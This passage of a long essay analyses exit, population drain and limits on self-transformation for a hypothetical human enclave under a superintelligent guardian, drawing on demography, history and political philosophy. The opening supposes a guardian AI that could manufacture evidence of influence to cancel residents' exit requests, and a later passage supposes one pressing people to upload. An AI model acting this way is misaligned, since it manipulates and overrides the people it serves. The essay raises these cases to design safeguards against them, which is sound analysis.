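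If safeguards were so strict that any sign of AI influence cancelled a request, a guardian that wanted to keep people could cancel every request, because everyone in the enclave has lived under its influence. It could also create evidence of influence by talking to applicants. A waiting period with a fixed end is safer than an authenticity test run by the guardian, because it delays the schoolteacher without giving anyone the power to refuse her.

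If 20 years of conversation with an AI can cast doubt on a decision to upload, 20 years of lessons about the horrors of life outside can cast just as much doubt on a decision to stay. But staying is usually easier to reverse, so when nobody can tell what an inhabitant really wants, there is some reason to let her stay for now and ask her again later.

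## Would free exit empty the enclave?

Even if nobody deceives the inhabitants and the outside civilization welcomes them, so many may choose to leave that no enclave remains. Drain means that the enclave shrinks or weakens because people leave. Births and returning emigrants can make up for even heavy emigration, but without them a small, steady outflow can eventually empty the enclave.

### Births against departures

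Let f be the number of children per woman who survive to adulthood, and e the share of each generation that leaves before having children. About half of all children are girls, so if nobody left, each generation would be f/2 times as large as the one before. With departures it is (f/2)(1 − e) times as large. The population holds steady when this equals 1, which gives a break-even share of e = 1 − 2/f.

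If women have six children each, two thirds of every generation can leave without shrinking the enclave. If they have 2.1, the limit is about 5%. If women in the enclave of one million have 2.1 children and 15% of each generation leaves, the population shrinks by about 11% per generation. After ten generations, or roughly 300 years, about 321,000 people remain. To make up for these departures, women would need to average 2.35 children.

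An enclave can also shrink without anyone leaving. The average American woman now has about 1.5 children. At that rate, each generation is three quarters the size of the last, and a million people become 56,000 after ten generations. Geruso and Spears (2026) report in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* that the number of children women have over their lifetimes has not recovered where it has fallen low. They add that government incentives can change the yearly figures without much changing family size. An enclave where people live much as they do now might therefore shrink for reasons unrelated to its border. The danger grows as it shrinks, because a threat that a large population could survive may wipe out a small one, as Spears and Geruso (2023) point out in *With a Whimper*.

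### Long lives and one-way exits

The calculation changes if the guardian's medicine abolishes aging. If nobody in the enclave dies or has children, and each inhabitant has the same chance h of leaving in any year, the population halves every ln 2/h years, where ln 2 is about 0.693. If 1% leave each year, it halves every 69 years. A lower rate takes longer, but any steady one-way exit eventually empties the enclave.

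The enclave need not empty if people who leave can return. Let h be the chance that a person inside leaves in a given year, and r the chance that a person who has left comes back. If x is the share of people inside, departures and returns balance when hx = r(1 − x), so the share inside settles at r/(h + r). With h at 1% and r at 0.5%, it settles at one third.

| Years after opening | Inhabitants if nobody can return | Inhabitants if 0.5% of leavers return each year |
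|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 368,000 | 482,000 |
| 300 | 50,000 | 341,000 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 333,000 |

A right to return might also encourage people to leave, because they would risk less by trying. If it doubled the exit rate from 1% to 2% a year, the enclave would settle at one fifth of its original size. For about the first 150 years, it would have fewer people than an enclave that allowed no returns and lost 1% a year. A council that judged the policy after 50 years would probably call it a failure, even though the enclave would eventually empty without it.

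The calculation also assumes that everyone who leaves could come back. Someone who has merged with a larger mind may no longer have a human self that could return. If one leaver in ten changed that much, an enclave without births would eventually empty, but after an initial adjustment its population would halve only about every 2,000 years.

The least realistic assumptions are that the rates stay constant and that people are all alike. If half the inhabitants had a 2% chance of leaving each year and the other half would never go, 1% would leave in the first year, just as before. But after 69 years 625,000 people would remain instead of 500,000, and the number would never fall below 500,000. A high early departure rate may therefore mean only that the people most inclined to leave are going first.

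### The Amish

The Amish face much the same choice in every generation. Most can see their neighbors' cars and phones daily, and they decide as young adults whether to join the church. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that at least 85% join. It also estimates that 421,200 Amish people lived in North America in June 2026, up 32% since 2017, and that their number doubles about every 20 years.

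These figures fit the formula well. The demographer Cory Anderson told Penn State that Amish women have 6.1 children on average and that about 85% of people born Amish remain. Each generation should then be 3.05 × 0.85, or about 2.6, times as large as the last. If a generation lasts 27 years, the population doubles in just under 20 years. Converts add almost nothing to this growth. Anderson's team found only 154 in the past 70 or 80 years. At this birth rate, two thirds of Amish children could leave and the population would still not shrink.

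The 85% retention rate is weaker evidence that Amish life satisfies nearly everyone born into it. The church may shun people who leave after baptism, so some may stay only to keep their families. However, Anderson says that those who leave tend to remain close to Amish communities, which suggests that many reject the church's rules but not the people.

Demographers disagree about how long a group like this can keep growing. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, show that a high-fertility group shrinks if its women have, on average, fewer than one daughter who keeps her parents' ways, unless enough outsiders join. They also find that fertility has fallen in 46 of 48 mostly developing countries and in all 16 groups into which they divide India's women. Galiani and Sosa, in *Composition Beats Collapse*,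 are more hopeful. In their model, groups with many children and few leavers persist, become a larger share of the population and eventually make the whole population grow.

The Amish record so far supports Galiani and Sosa, though the Amish birth rate has changed over time. *Amish fertility in the United States* finds that fertility among speakers of Pennsylvania Dutch, the German dialect most Amish use, rose in the late 2000s and then fell through 2021. Among Germanic-language speakers without phones, who may belong to stricter sects, fertility was higher in 2020–2021 than in 2000–2004.

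The same process could save an enclave by changing who lives in it. Suppose 100,000 of the one million inhabitants belong to families that have four children and lose a quarter of them to the outside. The other 900,000 have two children per woman and lose 30% of them. The small group grows by half each generation while the large one shrinks by 30%. The total population falls to about 646,000 after three generations and recovers to about 910,000 after five. By then, more than 80% of the inhabitants belong to the group that began as a tenth of the population. However, if 40% of that group's children who stayed in the enclave adopted the other group's habits, it would shrink too.

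So the enclave might survive without preserving the society its founders had in mind. If they wanted to keep a sample of 21st-century humanity, including skeptics and city dwellers, a population descended mainly from the enclave's most devoted families would fall short of that goal.

### East Germany

About 2.7 million people left East Germany for the West between its founding in 1949 and August 1961, out of a population of 18 to 19 million. That was a little over 1% a year, close to the rate in the table above. About half of those who left were under 25, and thousands of doctors, teachers and engineers were among them. Most could leave by taking a train to East Berlin and crossing into the western half of the city, where they found people who spoke their language and a government that treated them as citizens.

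The Berlin Wall ended the mass emigration from East Germany. Over the next 27 years only about 600,000 people left, many of them pensioners with the government's permission. Although the Wall did nothing to make people want to stay, the yearly exit rate fell by about 90% and the population remained fairly steady.

Hirschman returned to his theory of exit and voice in a 1993 essay, "Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic". He argued that for most of East Germany's existence, leaving had weakened protest. West Germany took in people who might have organized an opposition, and the East German government deported or sold some of its critics to the West. Poland and Hungary had no such neighbor, which helps explain their stronger opposition movements.

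In East Germany, departures and protests grew together in 1989. Hungary opened its border with Austria, East Germans crowded into West German embassies in Prague and Warsaw, and about 344,000 people, 2% of the population, left that year. In Leipzig some demonstrators shouted that they wanted to get out, and others answered, "We are staying here." Hirschman argued that leaving, normally private, had become public. In his account, people trying to leave met one another and became a crowd, and the sight of so many going shocked loyal citizens into demanding reform. The Wall opened on November 9, and within a year East Germany no longer existed.

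People kept leaving the former East after reunification. From 1991 to 2017, about 1.2 million more people moved from there to the West than in the other direction. Migration between the two then became roughly balanced. By that time, wages, pensions and public services in the East had improved a lot, and many of the people most eager to leave had already gone.

The comparison should worry anyone planning an enclave, because East and West Germany differed far less than ordinary human life and life as a superintelligence would. But most East Germans who left kept their language, their bodies and the prospect of an ordinary career. An inhabitant who had to give up all three might hesitate much longer.

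### Two islands

Niue, a coral island in the South Pacific, has governed itself in free association with New Zealand for half a century. Throughout that time its people have been New Zealand citizens, free to live and work there. Niue's population fell from about 5,200 in 1966 to 1,681 in the 2022 census, an average loss of 2% a year even after counting births. New Zealand's 2023 census recorded nearly 35,000 people who identify as Niuean, many of them born in New Zealand.

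Niue has lost most of its people but has not emptied. Its population fell fastest after an airport opened around 1970 and has stayed between about 1,600 and 1,800 since the early 2000s, whereas a constant 2% annual decline would halve it every 35 years. New Zealand has a legal duty to provide economic and administrative help, and its aid supports a school, a hospital and many government jobs that the island could not pay for alone. Families also keep their claims to land, so people who leave still have something to return to.

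In October 1961 a volcano erupted beside the only village on Tristan da Cunha, a British island in the South Atlantic, and the authorities evacuated all 264 islanders. Most of them spent nearly two years in England, where they had jobs, shops, television and doctors. They also caught unfamiliar infections, and several older people died. In December 1962 they voted 148 to 5 to go home, and most returned in 1963. A few years later 35 of them moved to England again, but most soon came back. Fewer than 250 people live on the island today.

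The vote carries unusual weight because the islanders had tried both lives, so nobody could say they preferred Tristan only because they had seen nothing else. The result might have been different after 20 years, when their children would have had English accents and English spouses. It also depended on their houses on the island being mostly still standing and unoccupied. A vote to return would be useless if the guardian had given the emptied enclave's land to someone else.

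### Who left the kibbutz

Israel's kibbutzim are a better test of how a community's rules affect how many people leave and which people they are. A kibbutz is a voluntary commune, typically of a few hundred people, whose members traditionally shared its income equally, whatever each of them earned. Any member could move to an Israeli city at will. *The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky 2007) treats this arrangement as a form of insurance. Young people promised to support one another before they knew how successful each would be, but those who turned out to earn the most could then do better by leaving.

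In his model, half the members turn out to be high earners and half low earners, and each has contributed property worth K to the kibbutz. If high earners produce 100 and low earners 60, each member's equal share is the average income, 80, plus K. A high earner could make 100 in the city but would have to leave the property behind, so she stays only if 80 + K is at least 100. She would stay if K were 25, since her share would be 105, but leave if K fell to 10 and her share to 90.

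In this model, equality pushes able members to leave because they pay for insurance they no longer need, but shared property discourages them from leaving because it is worth something only to members. Stanford Magazine quotes Abramitzky as saying "you can't take your house or your share of the kibbutz swimming pool." For many years, kibbutzim also discouraged members from going to college, which limited what they could earn elsewhere.

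If K is 10, the kibbutz could persuade high earners to stay by paying them 100, which would leave the low earners with 80. The low earners would also get 80 if the high earners left, since they would have their own 60 and twice as much property each. So the low earners lose nothing financially by giving up equality to keep the high earners, and they also keep their neighbors' company.

A financial crisis allowed Abramitzky to test the theory. In 1985 the Israeli government raised interest rates sharply to stop inflation, and many kibbutzim could not repay their debts. They had guaranteed one another's debts, but a later regulation ended this. After that, each kibbutz's wealth depended largely on when it had happened to borrow. Because much of the difference in wealth came from luck, Abramitzky could compare rich and poor kibbutzim with less risk that some hidden difference between their members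 explained the results.

He used census records that followed the same people from 1983 to 1995, when all kibbutzim still shared equally, along with separate data on 184 kibbutzim. More than 20% of members left over those 12 years, or about 2% a year.

- Having at least a high school education raised the chance of leaving by 9.8 percentage points. People in highly skilled jobs were over 8 points more likely to leave, and people in low-skilled jobs over 9 points less likely.
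- Once in the city, the leavers earned more than city natives with similar observable characteristics.
- Richer kibbutzim lost fewer people. They were also more likely to keep equal sharing later, when others gave it up. A kibbutz one standard deviation richer than average had about a 26% chance of keeping it, compared with 14% for the average kibbutz.
- Socialist voting had no measurable effect on the number who left. More socialist kibbutzim did keep more equality, but wealth explained 14% of the variation in equality by itself and ideology only 6%.

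The last result needs some caution because votes are a crude measure of belief in a way of life. The period is also short, and *Review of: The Mystery of the Kibbutz* advises care in applying results from 1983–1995 to the rest of the century covered by Abramitzky's later book.

Kibbutzim with older members also moved further from equality, even though pensioners might seem to gain the most from equal shares. Abramitzky's explanation is that old people can hardly start again elsewhere and depend on the work of the young, so they lose the most when the young leave. In an enclave, the people least able or willing to transform themselves would be in the same position.

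### Why they came back

The kibbutz movement lost close to 15,000 members between 1995 and 2003, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Return of kids fuels kibbutz growth*. Most kibbutzim then let members keep part of what they earned but kept a safety net. By 2007 more people were moving in than leaving, according to Israel Hayom's *Kibbutzim get new lease on life as Israelis flee urban rat race*. A few years later the population reached about 140,000, 21% above its 2004 level, according to The Times of Israel's *Kibbutz membership at all-time high*.

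Many of the newcomers had grown up there. At Kibbutz Hatzor, only 7% of members were under 50 in 2004. The share rose to 35% as grown children who had left in their early twenties returned with spouses and children, according to The Forward's *Kibbutz Culture Changes — and Kids Come Back*. They began to return only after Hatzor had made each household financially independent. A woman who rejoined Kibbutz Hulda told the Taipei Times (2010) that privatization was the deciding factor, because she could now have the community and keep her standard of living.

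Re-entry slowed the loss of members here, but the place people returned to had given up its defining rule. Abramitzky had predicted that less equality would mean fewer departures, and the figures fit. The reforms were probably not the only cause, since the financial crisis had also passed and many families wanted to leave the cities.

Re-entry can also be selective. In *Testing Self-Selection in Migration*, Abramitzky found that people who joined kibbutzim had earned less beforehand than people who did not. Kibbutzim responded by screening applicants and making them live there for a trial period. An enclave that took back everyone might likewise receive mostly people who had fared badly outside. That would burden the other inhabitants if they had to support the returnees, but a guardian with vast resources could easily supply the food and housing itself.

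For the same reason, the kibbutz is a poor guide to who would leave an enclave first. A surgeon in the enclave would not have to share her salary with less productive neighbors if the guardian were paying for everyone, and her skill would not be worth much to a civilization with better surgeons. The first to leave might instead be the curious, the lonely or the seriously ill.

Shared property raises a harder problem, because the payment that makes leaving possible also removes what kept kibbutz members from leaving. Five members might earn 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60 a year, while their common property yields another 50. Equal shares come to 90, so the member who earns 100 leaves. The other four now share 350, or 87.5 each, so the member who earns 90 leaves too. The last three share 260, or about 87 each, which is more than any of them could earn alone, so they stay.

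If each member can take a fifth of the property on leaving, everyone has that income of 10 wherever they live, so each compares only her own earnings with the average. The top remaining earner always earns more than the average, so members leave one after another until only the lowest earner is left. An enclave that pays people who leave should therefore not rely on shared property to keep them. It needs to be somewhere they would choose to live even when they could take their share elsewhere.

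### When departures feed on themselves

In the five-member example, each departure gives the next member a reason to go. Such a cascade can happen even if members share no income. Suppose a village school in the enclave has 24 pupils and closes if it has fewer than 20. Three families with two children each move away, the school closes, and a dozen families that were content now have to choose between a long journey every morning and leaving too. Choirs, football leagues and small languages can collapse in the same way. Each departure can also make it harder for those who remain to find a partner.

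The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in a 1978 article how sensitive such cascades are to small differences between people. Suppose that in a village of 100 people, one will leave whatever happens, another will leave once one person has gone, another once two have gone, and so on up to 99. All 100 leave. If the villager who needed to see one departure needs to see two instead, the first person leaves, nobody follows, and 99 stay. Someone who interviewed the residents of both villages beforehand would have found them almost identical. Years of low emigration are therefore weak evidence that an enclave is safe from a cascade.

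A cascade can also be gradual. Suppose 1% of the one million leave in the first year, and the exit rate rises as the population falls, reaching 2% when half the people remain and 4% when a quarter do. About 10,000 people then leave every year, and the enclave is empty after 100 years. At a constant exit rate of 1%, it would still have 368,000 inhabitants.

Conditions outside can also speed up departures. The first Niuean to settle in Auckland had to manage among strangers, but later arrivals could stay with cousins and attend a Niuean church. People who leave an enclave would likewise send back news, advice and invitations. Honest information of this kind makes exit a more real option, but it can also make the enclave empty faster.

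Departures can also make staying more attractive. If the best houses and lakeside plots are scarce, each departure leaves more for those who remain. The people who disliked the place are no longer there to complain about it, and the others may feel closer to one another. A guardian could also maintain services as the population falls, keeping the school open for four pupils much as New Zealand's money has kept Niue's hospital open. But it could not replace the missing classmates unless it populated the village with artificial people, and then it would be unclear in what sense the enclave was still human.

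### Why some communities last

High birth rates have kept the Amish from shrinking, but Tristan's people voted to return without such growth, and Niue's population has stopped shrinking without it. Tristan, Niue and the Amish all offer something a person cannot take with her or easily find elsewhere, such as family land, a church or neighbors she has always known. Kibbutz members had a swimming pool, which any city could provide once Israelis grew richer. A guardian that tried to keep people by offering comfort would have the same problem, because the outside civilization could probably offer more.

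The communities that last also give discontented people somewhere to go without leaving altogether. The Amish founded 43 new settlements in North America in the year to June 2026, and Elizabethtown College lists resolving church or leadership conflicts among the reasons for starting one. A family unhappy with its bishop can move to another settlement and remain Amish. East Germans unhappy with their government had no such option short of leaving the country. A million people in an enclave could divide themselves among 20 towns with different schools, customs and rules about medicine. Some who would otherwise have left for good might then move to another town instead.

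Change from within can also keep people from leaving. Kibbutzim that gave up equal pay lost part of their character, but their children came back. In surveys reported by the Jerusalem Institute, the share of members who often thought about leaving fell from 18% in 2002 to 7% later. An enclave's council could likewise change its rules if it treated departures as a sign that something was wrong. This would be harder if the founders had permanently fixed rules such as the Exodus Accord's ban on raising ordinary abilities. The schoolteacher who wants a faster memory could then never win the one change that would keep her there.

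But none of these communities has had a neighbor that kept improving for centuries at the speed of a superintelligence. Suppose only one inhabitant in 1,000 left in the first year, and the outside became attractive enough to double that rate every 50 years. If nobody died, had children or came back, half the people would be gone after about 170 years and 99% after 300. If the rate stayed at one in 1,000, it would take almost 700 years for half to leave. Nobody can know whether the attraction would grow like this. Many people might find the outside less appealing as it became stranger, because they could no longer imagine themselves living there.

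The enclave does not need to stay large to survive. Tristan has lasted with a few hundred people, although it depends on ships, medical supplies and occasional specialists from overseas. A guardian that kept the enclave's land and services in place could let nine tenths of its million residents leave, and the remaining 100,000 would still have a city, a university and a choice of whom to marry.

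## May leaving or self-transformation be restricted for the sake of those who stay?

A large enclave could survive losing most of its people, but a smaller one might run out of doctors or teachers. Its council might then want to stop some people from leaving. Human governments have been tempted to do the same, and international law limits what they may do.

### The right to leave and its limits

Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own, and to return to their own. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) makes the right to leave binding on states that have joined the treaty. It also lets them restrict departures to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights and freedoms of others. The last ground matters most for an enclave, because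 the people who stay might claim a right to a working community.

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 27* (1999) explains how states should apply the article. A restriction has to meet four requirements:

- A law must define it precisely, without giving officials unlimited discretion.
- It must be necessary for one of the purposes listed in the treaty.
- It must work, intrude on people less than any other measure that would work, and be in proportion to the interest it protects.
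- It must respect people's other rights and not discriminate, for example by sex, religion or political opinion.

The committee adds that restrictions must remain the exception. People need not say why they are leaving or how long they will be away, and a state may not keep someone merely because she knows state secrets. The committee also objects to less direct obstacles, such as passport fees far above the cost of issuing a passport, unreasonable delays, demands for a supporting statement from an employer, and the expulsion of applicants' children from school.

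Suppose the council bars doctors from leaving without the hospital director's consent. That rule fails the first requirement, because the director could refuse for any reason. A rule that surgeons must give three months' notice, so that their patients can find someone else, would probably pass. A ban on leaving that is meant to keep the population up could not pass, because everyone counts toward the population, so the ban would apply to every inhabitant and leaving would become the exception.

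### Brock and Blake on keeping doctors at home

In *Debating Brain Drain* (2015), the philosophers Gillian Brock and Michael Blake debate whether poor countries may restrict the emigration of skilled workers, which is a harder case. *Justice, Fairness, and the Brain Drain* (Blake and Brock 2016) gives figures that show how serious the losses can be. In 2000, Ghana trained 250 nurses and lost 500 to emigration. Malawi had one physician for every 50,000 people, while Japan had about 105 for the same number.

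Brock thinks that a poor but legitimate government may require graduates to work in the country for a short period, such as a year, or may tax them for some years after they leave. The students must have known the terms when they accepted their training, and the terms must not demand unreasonable sacrifices. Her argument is partly about fairness. Poor taxpayers paid for the training because they expected medical care in return, and a graduate who leaves at once deprives them of that return. Brock is even more concerned about institutions, since educated people do much to build effective courts, hospitals and government departments.

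Blake argues that a state may govern the people inside its borders but has no right to make them stay. He compares four ways Malawi might obtain a year of a doctor's work. It could kidnap a doctor from Japan, or stop a Japanese doctor visiting as a tourist from going home. It could force a Malawian who trained as a doctor, but prefers to work in her father's restaurant, to practice medicine. Or it could stop a Malawian doctor from emigrating. Blake expects nearly everyone to condemn the first three, even though each would save lives, and he thinks the fourth is wrong for the same reason, which is that it treats a person as a resource for others to use.

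Brock's doctor, unlike the tourist, accepted the terms in advance, and readers disagree about how much this matters to Blake. In a review that shares the book's title, *Debating Brain Drain*, Kolers says that Blake would not let a state hold someone to a promise to stay, even for one day, except in an extreme emergency. Carens (2016), in *Expanding the Brain Drain Debate*, cites a passage where Blake gives a "very qualified yes" to contracts that limit emigration for a time, and concludes that Brock and Blake agree on every important principle. The passages may be compatible if a government can demand repayment from a doctor who breaks her contract but cannot stop her from leaving.

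Oberman (2016), in *Emigration in a Time of Cholera*, thinks that only an emergency could justify keeping people in, and sets five conditions. The restriction must be necessary, effective and proportionate. The workers it keeps in must have a duty to help their compatriots and a duty to do so in person. They have no duty to help in person if they could help enough by sending money, or if staying would mean poverty, danger or separation from their families. The necessity condition also rules out emergencies that the government created itself. Oberman accepts that East Germany may have needed the Berlin Wall to keep functioning, but not that anyone needed the East German regime.

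Blake (2016) replies in *Ethics, Politics, and Emigration* that a moral duty isn't enough to justify force. People may have a duty to give to charity, or even to become vegans, but that doesn't entitle the state to make them do it. Kollar, in *The Distinction Between Taxation and Public Service*, likewise separates what skilled workers owe from what a state may compel.

Very little of this would justify locking people into an enclave. Brock's argument is about poor countries, whereas an enclave would not need to keep its doctors, because the guardian could treat the patients. The guardian could not replace the company of the people who leave, but company is what a government has the least right to demand. A surgeon might owe a year of surgery to the people who paid for her training, but she would not owe them her friendship, because they did not pay for that.

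Brock's argument is stronger for an enclave that refuses AI medicine, as kh's galaxy does in its main version. Suppose such an enclave has 3,000 doctors and 150 leave each year. If doctors must work for another year before leaving, nobody leaves in the first year, and 150 leave each year after that. The enclave then has 150 more doctors than it would have had without the rule, or 5% of the original number. This gives the medical school a little time to admit more students, but it doesn't stop the loss. If the council kept extending the delay, the rule would become the ban that Blake fears.

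### Sealing the enclave by consent

The founders of an enclave might choose to have no exit and no news from outside. Nobody would be holding them against their will at the start. They could compare themselves to Ulysses in Homer's *Odyssey*, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without being lured to his death. He tells the crew not to release him even if he begs. The ropes help him do what he wants on reflection. An outside civilization of superintelligences could be far more tempting than the Sirens, and people who value an ordinary life might reasonably want protection from its offers.

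The founders could also say that sealing the border makes some ways of life possible. A couple might be more willing to have five children, or a village to spend 30 years restoring a forest, if they knew the others could not leave halfway through.

But Ulysses was tied up for a short time, knew exactly what would distort his judgment, and could expect to be grateful afterward. Someone who helps to seal an enclave at 30 and wants to leave at 70 may simply have learned more about life there. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron contrasts two people who give a friend a key. One hands over his car keys before a party because he expects to get drunk. The other, Bridget, settles on a religious belief after years of doubt, locks up her theology books, and asks her friend never to return the key. Months later, her doubts return and she wants to read the books again.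 The friend should keep the drunk man's keys, but refusing Bridget would mean taking sides in her disagreement with herself.

A ban on news has the same effect on the whole enclave as locking Bridget's library. If the founders sealed the border because the outside was dangerous, and the outside became safe 50 years later, no one inside would find out.

Some philosophers would still give the earlier decision great weight. Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who expects to inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants. He fears that he will become selfish with age, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later begs her to. She might feel that she owes her loyalty to the young man she married. But the nobleman is giving away property, and in middle age he will still be free to leave home. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart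 Mill argued that respect for freedom could not require letting people sell themselves into slavery, because they would give up all their future freedom. A permanent seal is less extreme than slavery, but it has the same defect of taking away every later chance to reconsider.

The founders' children have an even stronger objection, because they never agreed to anything. Thomas Jefferson argued in a 1789 letter to James Madison that one generation has no right to bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time.

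Jefferson's reasoning also counts against a milder version of the proposal in *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, in which the ban on AGI lasts only 100 years. If the founders are between 20 and 60 when the enclave closes, and everyone lives to 90, the last founder dies 30 years before the ban ends. A girl born in year 25 would live under it until she was 75.

The founders might reply that no child chooses where to be born, and that parents have always moved to remote places. Both points are true, but a child raised on a remote island can leave by boat when she is older, and nobody will turn her back. Feinberg's argument that adults should keep a child's future open applies at least as strongly to a sealed border as to poor schooling.

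A seal could respect both the founders and their descendants if it bound each person separately and for a limited time. A founder might agree to stay for ten years, with the option to renew, and her daughter could decide for herself at 18. The agreement would still keep the founder from leaving on impulse, but if she still wanted to leave when the term ended, she could. The forest project would have no guarantee beyond ten years, though few human projects have one.

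The ban on news keeps information even from residents who want it. People may refuse information about themselves, as some patients do when a genetic test could show that they will develop an incurable disease, but a patient who does not want her own result has no right to stop her brother from learning his. News would be hard to confine to those who wanted it. The council could put a library at the border and keep outside broadcasts out of the streets and schools. But residents who used the library would tell their neighbors some of what they read, and the council could prevent that only by policing private conversations.

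### A right to change one's own body

Most people who want to transform themselves may have no wish to leave. The best-known argument for letting them transform is in *Morphological Freedom* (Sandberg, 2013), which Anders Sandberg first gave as a talk in 2001. He reasons that people with a right to live and to seek happiness must be free to act, and that this freedom is worth little if others control their bodies. Some people's idea of happiness requires a different body, so he concludes that they must be free to change the one they have. He treats this as a negative right, so a man who wants green skin cannot demand help in getting it.

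Morphological freedom also includes the right not to change. Sandberg imagines a health official who wants to save money by curing every disabled person, including those who see their disability as part of who they are. Sandberg thinks people will defend the right to refuse more reliably if they also value the right to change. Laws based only on fear of a new treatment lose support once the treatment becomes familiar.

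People in an enclave may one day need to refuse a guardian that would find them easier to look after as uploads. Sandberg's argument suggests that they can protect themselves best by also defending their neighbors' right to change. But a right to refuse change does not imply a right to change. A person can have a right that nobody inject her with heroin without having a right to inject herself. The council could therefore protect everyone from forced enhancement and still restrict voluntary enhancement if it had good enough reasons.

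Sandberg concedes in a later chapter, *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, that the right by itself does little to determine its limits, and that duties to other people can restrict it. Defenders of limits usually cite danger, competitive pressure, or the loss of something distinctively human.

### Danger to neighbors

In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) proposed a treaty to prevent changes to the human species. It would forbid anyone to start a pregnancy by cloning a person or by using deliberately modified genetic material. They feared that altered humans might become a separate species that regarded ordinary people as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter, or that ordinary people might see the danger and attack them first.

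The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied in "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005) that humanity is unlikely to split into two separate species. He expects a continuous range of people with different modifications, overlapping with unmodified people. He also points out that the tallest 90% of the population could already join forces to kill or enslave the shortest 10%, and that well-organized societies prevent this.

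Bostrom's comparison with height is reassuring only about small differences, because height gives people little advantage in a conflict. Nobody knows whether human laws would restrain a group that could outthink every judge and police officer. In an enclave, the guardian could restrain such a group, since it would be far more powerful than any enhanced inhabitant. The danger from enhanced people is therefore a better reason to limit self-transformation in a place such as kh's galaxy, where the AI only enforces the ban on AGI.

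It is also a reason to restrict dangerous abilities and not enhancement in general. Sandberg describes Todd Huffman, who had a magnet implanted in a fingertip and can now feel the fields around motors and electric cables. No ordinary human has this sense, but it threatens nobody. The Exodus Accord would presumably forbid the implant because it repairs nothing. A rule based on danger would allow it, but might forbid a small increase in someone's ability to design viruses.

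The greater danger to those who stay may be political. In "Moral Status and Human Enhancement" (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that being a person is probably a threshold. On this view, anyone who can understand moral reasons and answer for their actions has full moral status, and doing so better does not raise it. Enhanced people would then not count for more, morally, than everyone else, but they might still treat others as lesser beings or organize work and politics in ways that ordinary people could not follow.

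Suppose 50,000 enhanced inhabitants decide that nobody else understands the enclave's budget well enough to vote on it. On Buchanan's view, the other 950,000 keep their full moral status, but they could lose their votes. The enclave could prevent this by expelling the 50,000, but a less drastic way is to guarantee in law that any adult who meets the ordinary human standard of competence may vote, however clever other people become.

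The treaty that Annas and colleagues wanted never came into force. McCook reported in *UN bans reproductive cloning* that a UN committee narrowly backed a non-binding text against human cloning in February 2005. Even the full treaty would have left adults free to change themselves in ways their children could not inherit. That distinction would be useful in an enclave, because a child altered before birth did not choose the alteration. If the law required all enhanced people to leave, she would have to go because of her parents' decision.

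### Pressure to keep up

Suppose two equally good candidates apply for a job that each values at 10. Each has an even chance of getting it, which is worth 5 on average. An enhancement would guarantee the job to either candidate if the other didn't have it, but both dislike the idea of changing themselves, and each counts doing so as a loss of 2.

| | The other stays ordinary | The other enhances |
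|---|---|---|
| She stays ordinary | 5 | 0 |
| She enhances | 8 | 3 |

Each candidate gets more by enhancing, whatever the other does, so both enhance and get 3 each, when they could have had 5 each if neither had. A ban would make both better off by their own standards, so no one could accuse the council of forcing its values on them.

Sandberg doubts that everyone would choose to transform themselves. He thinks a society that values diversity also values people who refuse, and that refusing appeals to some people precisely because most don't refuse. He may be right about fashion, but this doesn't help a candidate who needs a job and feels pressure to transform to get it.

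The case for a ban is weaker if the enhancement does more than help someone beat a rival. If it also made work more satisfying, adding 3 to each candidate's payoff, both would get 6 when both enhanced, and a ban would leave each of them 1 worse off. A better memory might make a surgeon's work more satisfying, and it would help her patients too. Losing a job to an enhanced rival would also matter less than it does today in an enclave where the guardian provides food, housing and medicine. The council could relieve most of the remaining pressure by reserving some jobs and contests for people without enhancements. Sports federations already ban certain drugs in competition without trying to ban them everywhere.

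### Losing what the enclave is for

If the enclave exists so that human life can continue, its inhabitants could defeat that purpose without anyone leaving. They might enhance themselves a little in each generation until the founders would no longer recognize any of them as ordinary humans. People who came for an ordinary life would then have lost it, even if no one had harmed them or taken their jobs.

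Sandberg replies that the desire to change oneself is part of human nature, so a humanity without it would be unlike any known culture. But a desire can be part of human nature even if fulfilling it would not be. People have always wanted to live forever, for example, but a society of immortals would be very different from any that has existed.

A survey that Sandberg cites gives some reason to expect slower change. Between 35% and 54% of the students questioned were willing to enhance traits such as reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness, but only 13% would enhance their empathy and 9% their kindness. They were reluctant to change traits they saw as central to who they were. However, the students were only thinking about drugs, and living for centuries among enhanced neighbors might change which traits they see as central.

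The inhabitants who dislike enhancement have a real interest at stake, since conversation, school and friendship depend on people being roughly alike. But a devout villager also loses something when her neighbors abandon their religion, and few people now think she may forbid them to. She can reasonably ask for somewhere to live among people who share her way of life. The rule in a train's quiet car works similarly, since it applies only to that car and passengers who want to talk can sit elsewhere on the train.

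### "Transform, but then leave"

Moravec's escape clause and the Exodus Accord go further by requiring anyone who wants to change beyond the permitted limits to leave Earth. Europe once had a similar rule for religion. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg let the princes of the Holy Roman Empire choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their territories. Subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave with their families.

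This was better than executing heretics, and for many people it was a real compromise. But they still had to give up their homes to keep their beliefs, and rulers could easily abuse the arrangement. In 1731 the archbishop of Salzburg ordered about 20,000 Protestants to leave and gave those without land eight days to do so.

The comparison fits the schoolteacher who wants a faster memory, since she threatens her neighbors no more than a Lutheran did. It doesn't fit someone who wants to become a mind the size of a city. *The Age of Robots* describes freely growing superintelligence as too dangerous for Earth, and no quiet district could contain it. Whether the clause is a compromise or a penalty therefore depends on where it draws the line. Moravec's broad human bounds would allow the schoolteacher's faster memory, but the Accord's ban on raising any ordinary ability would not.

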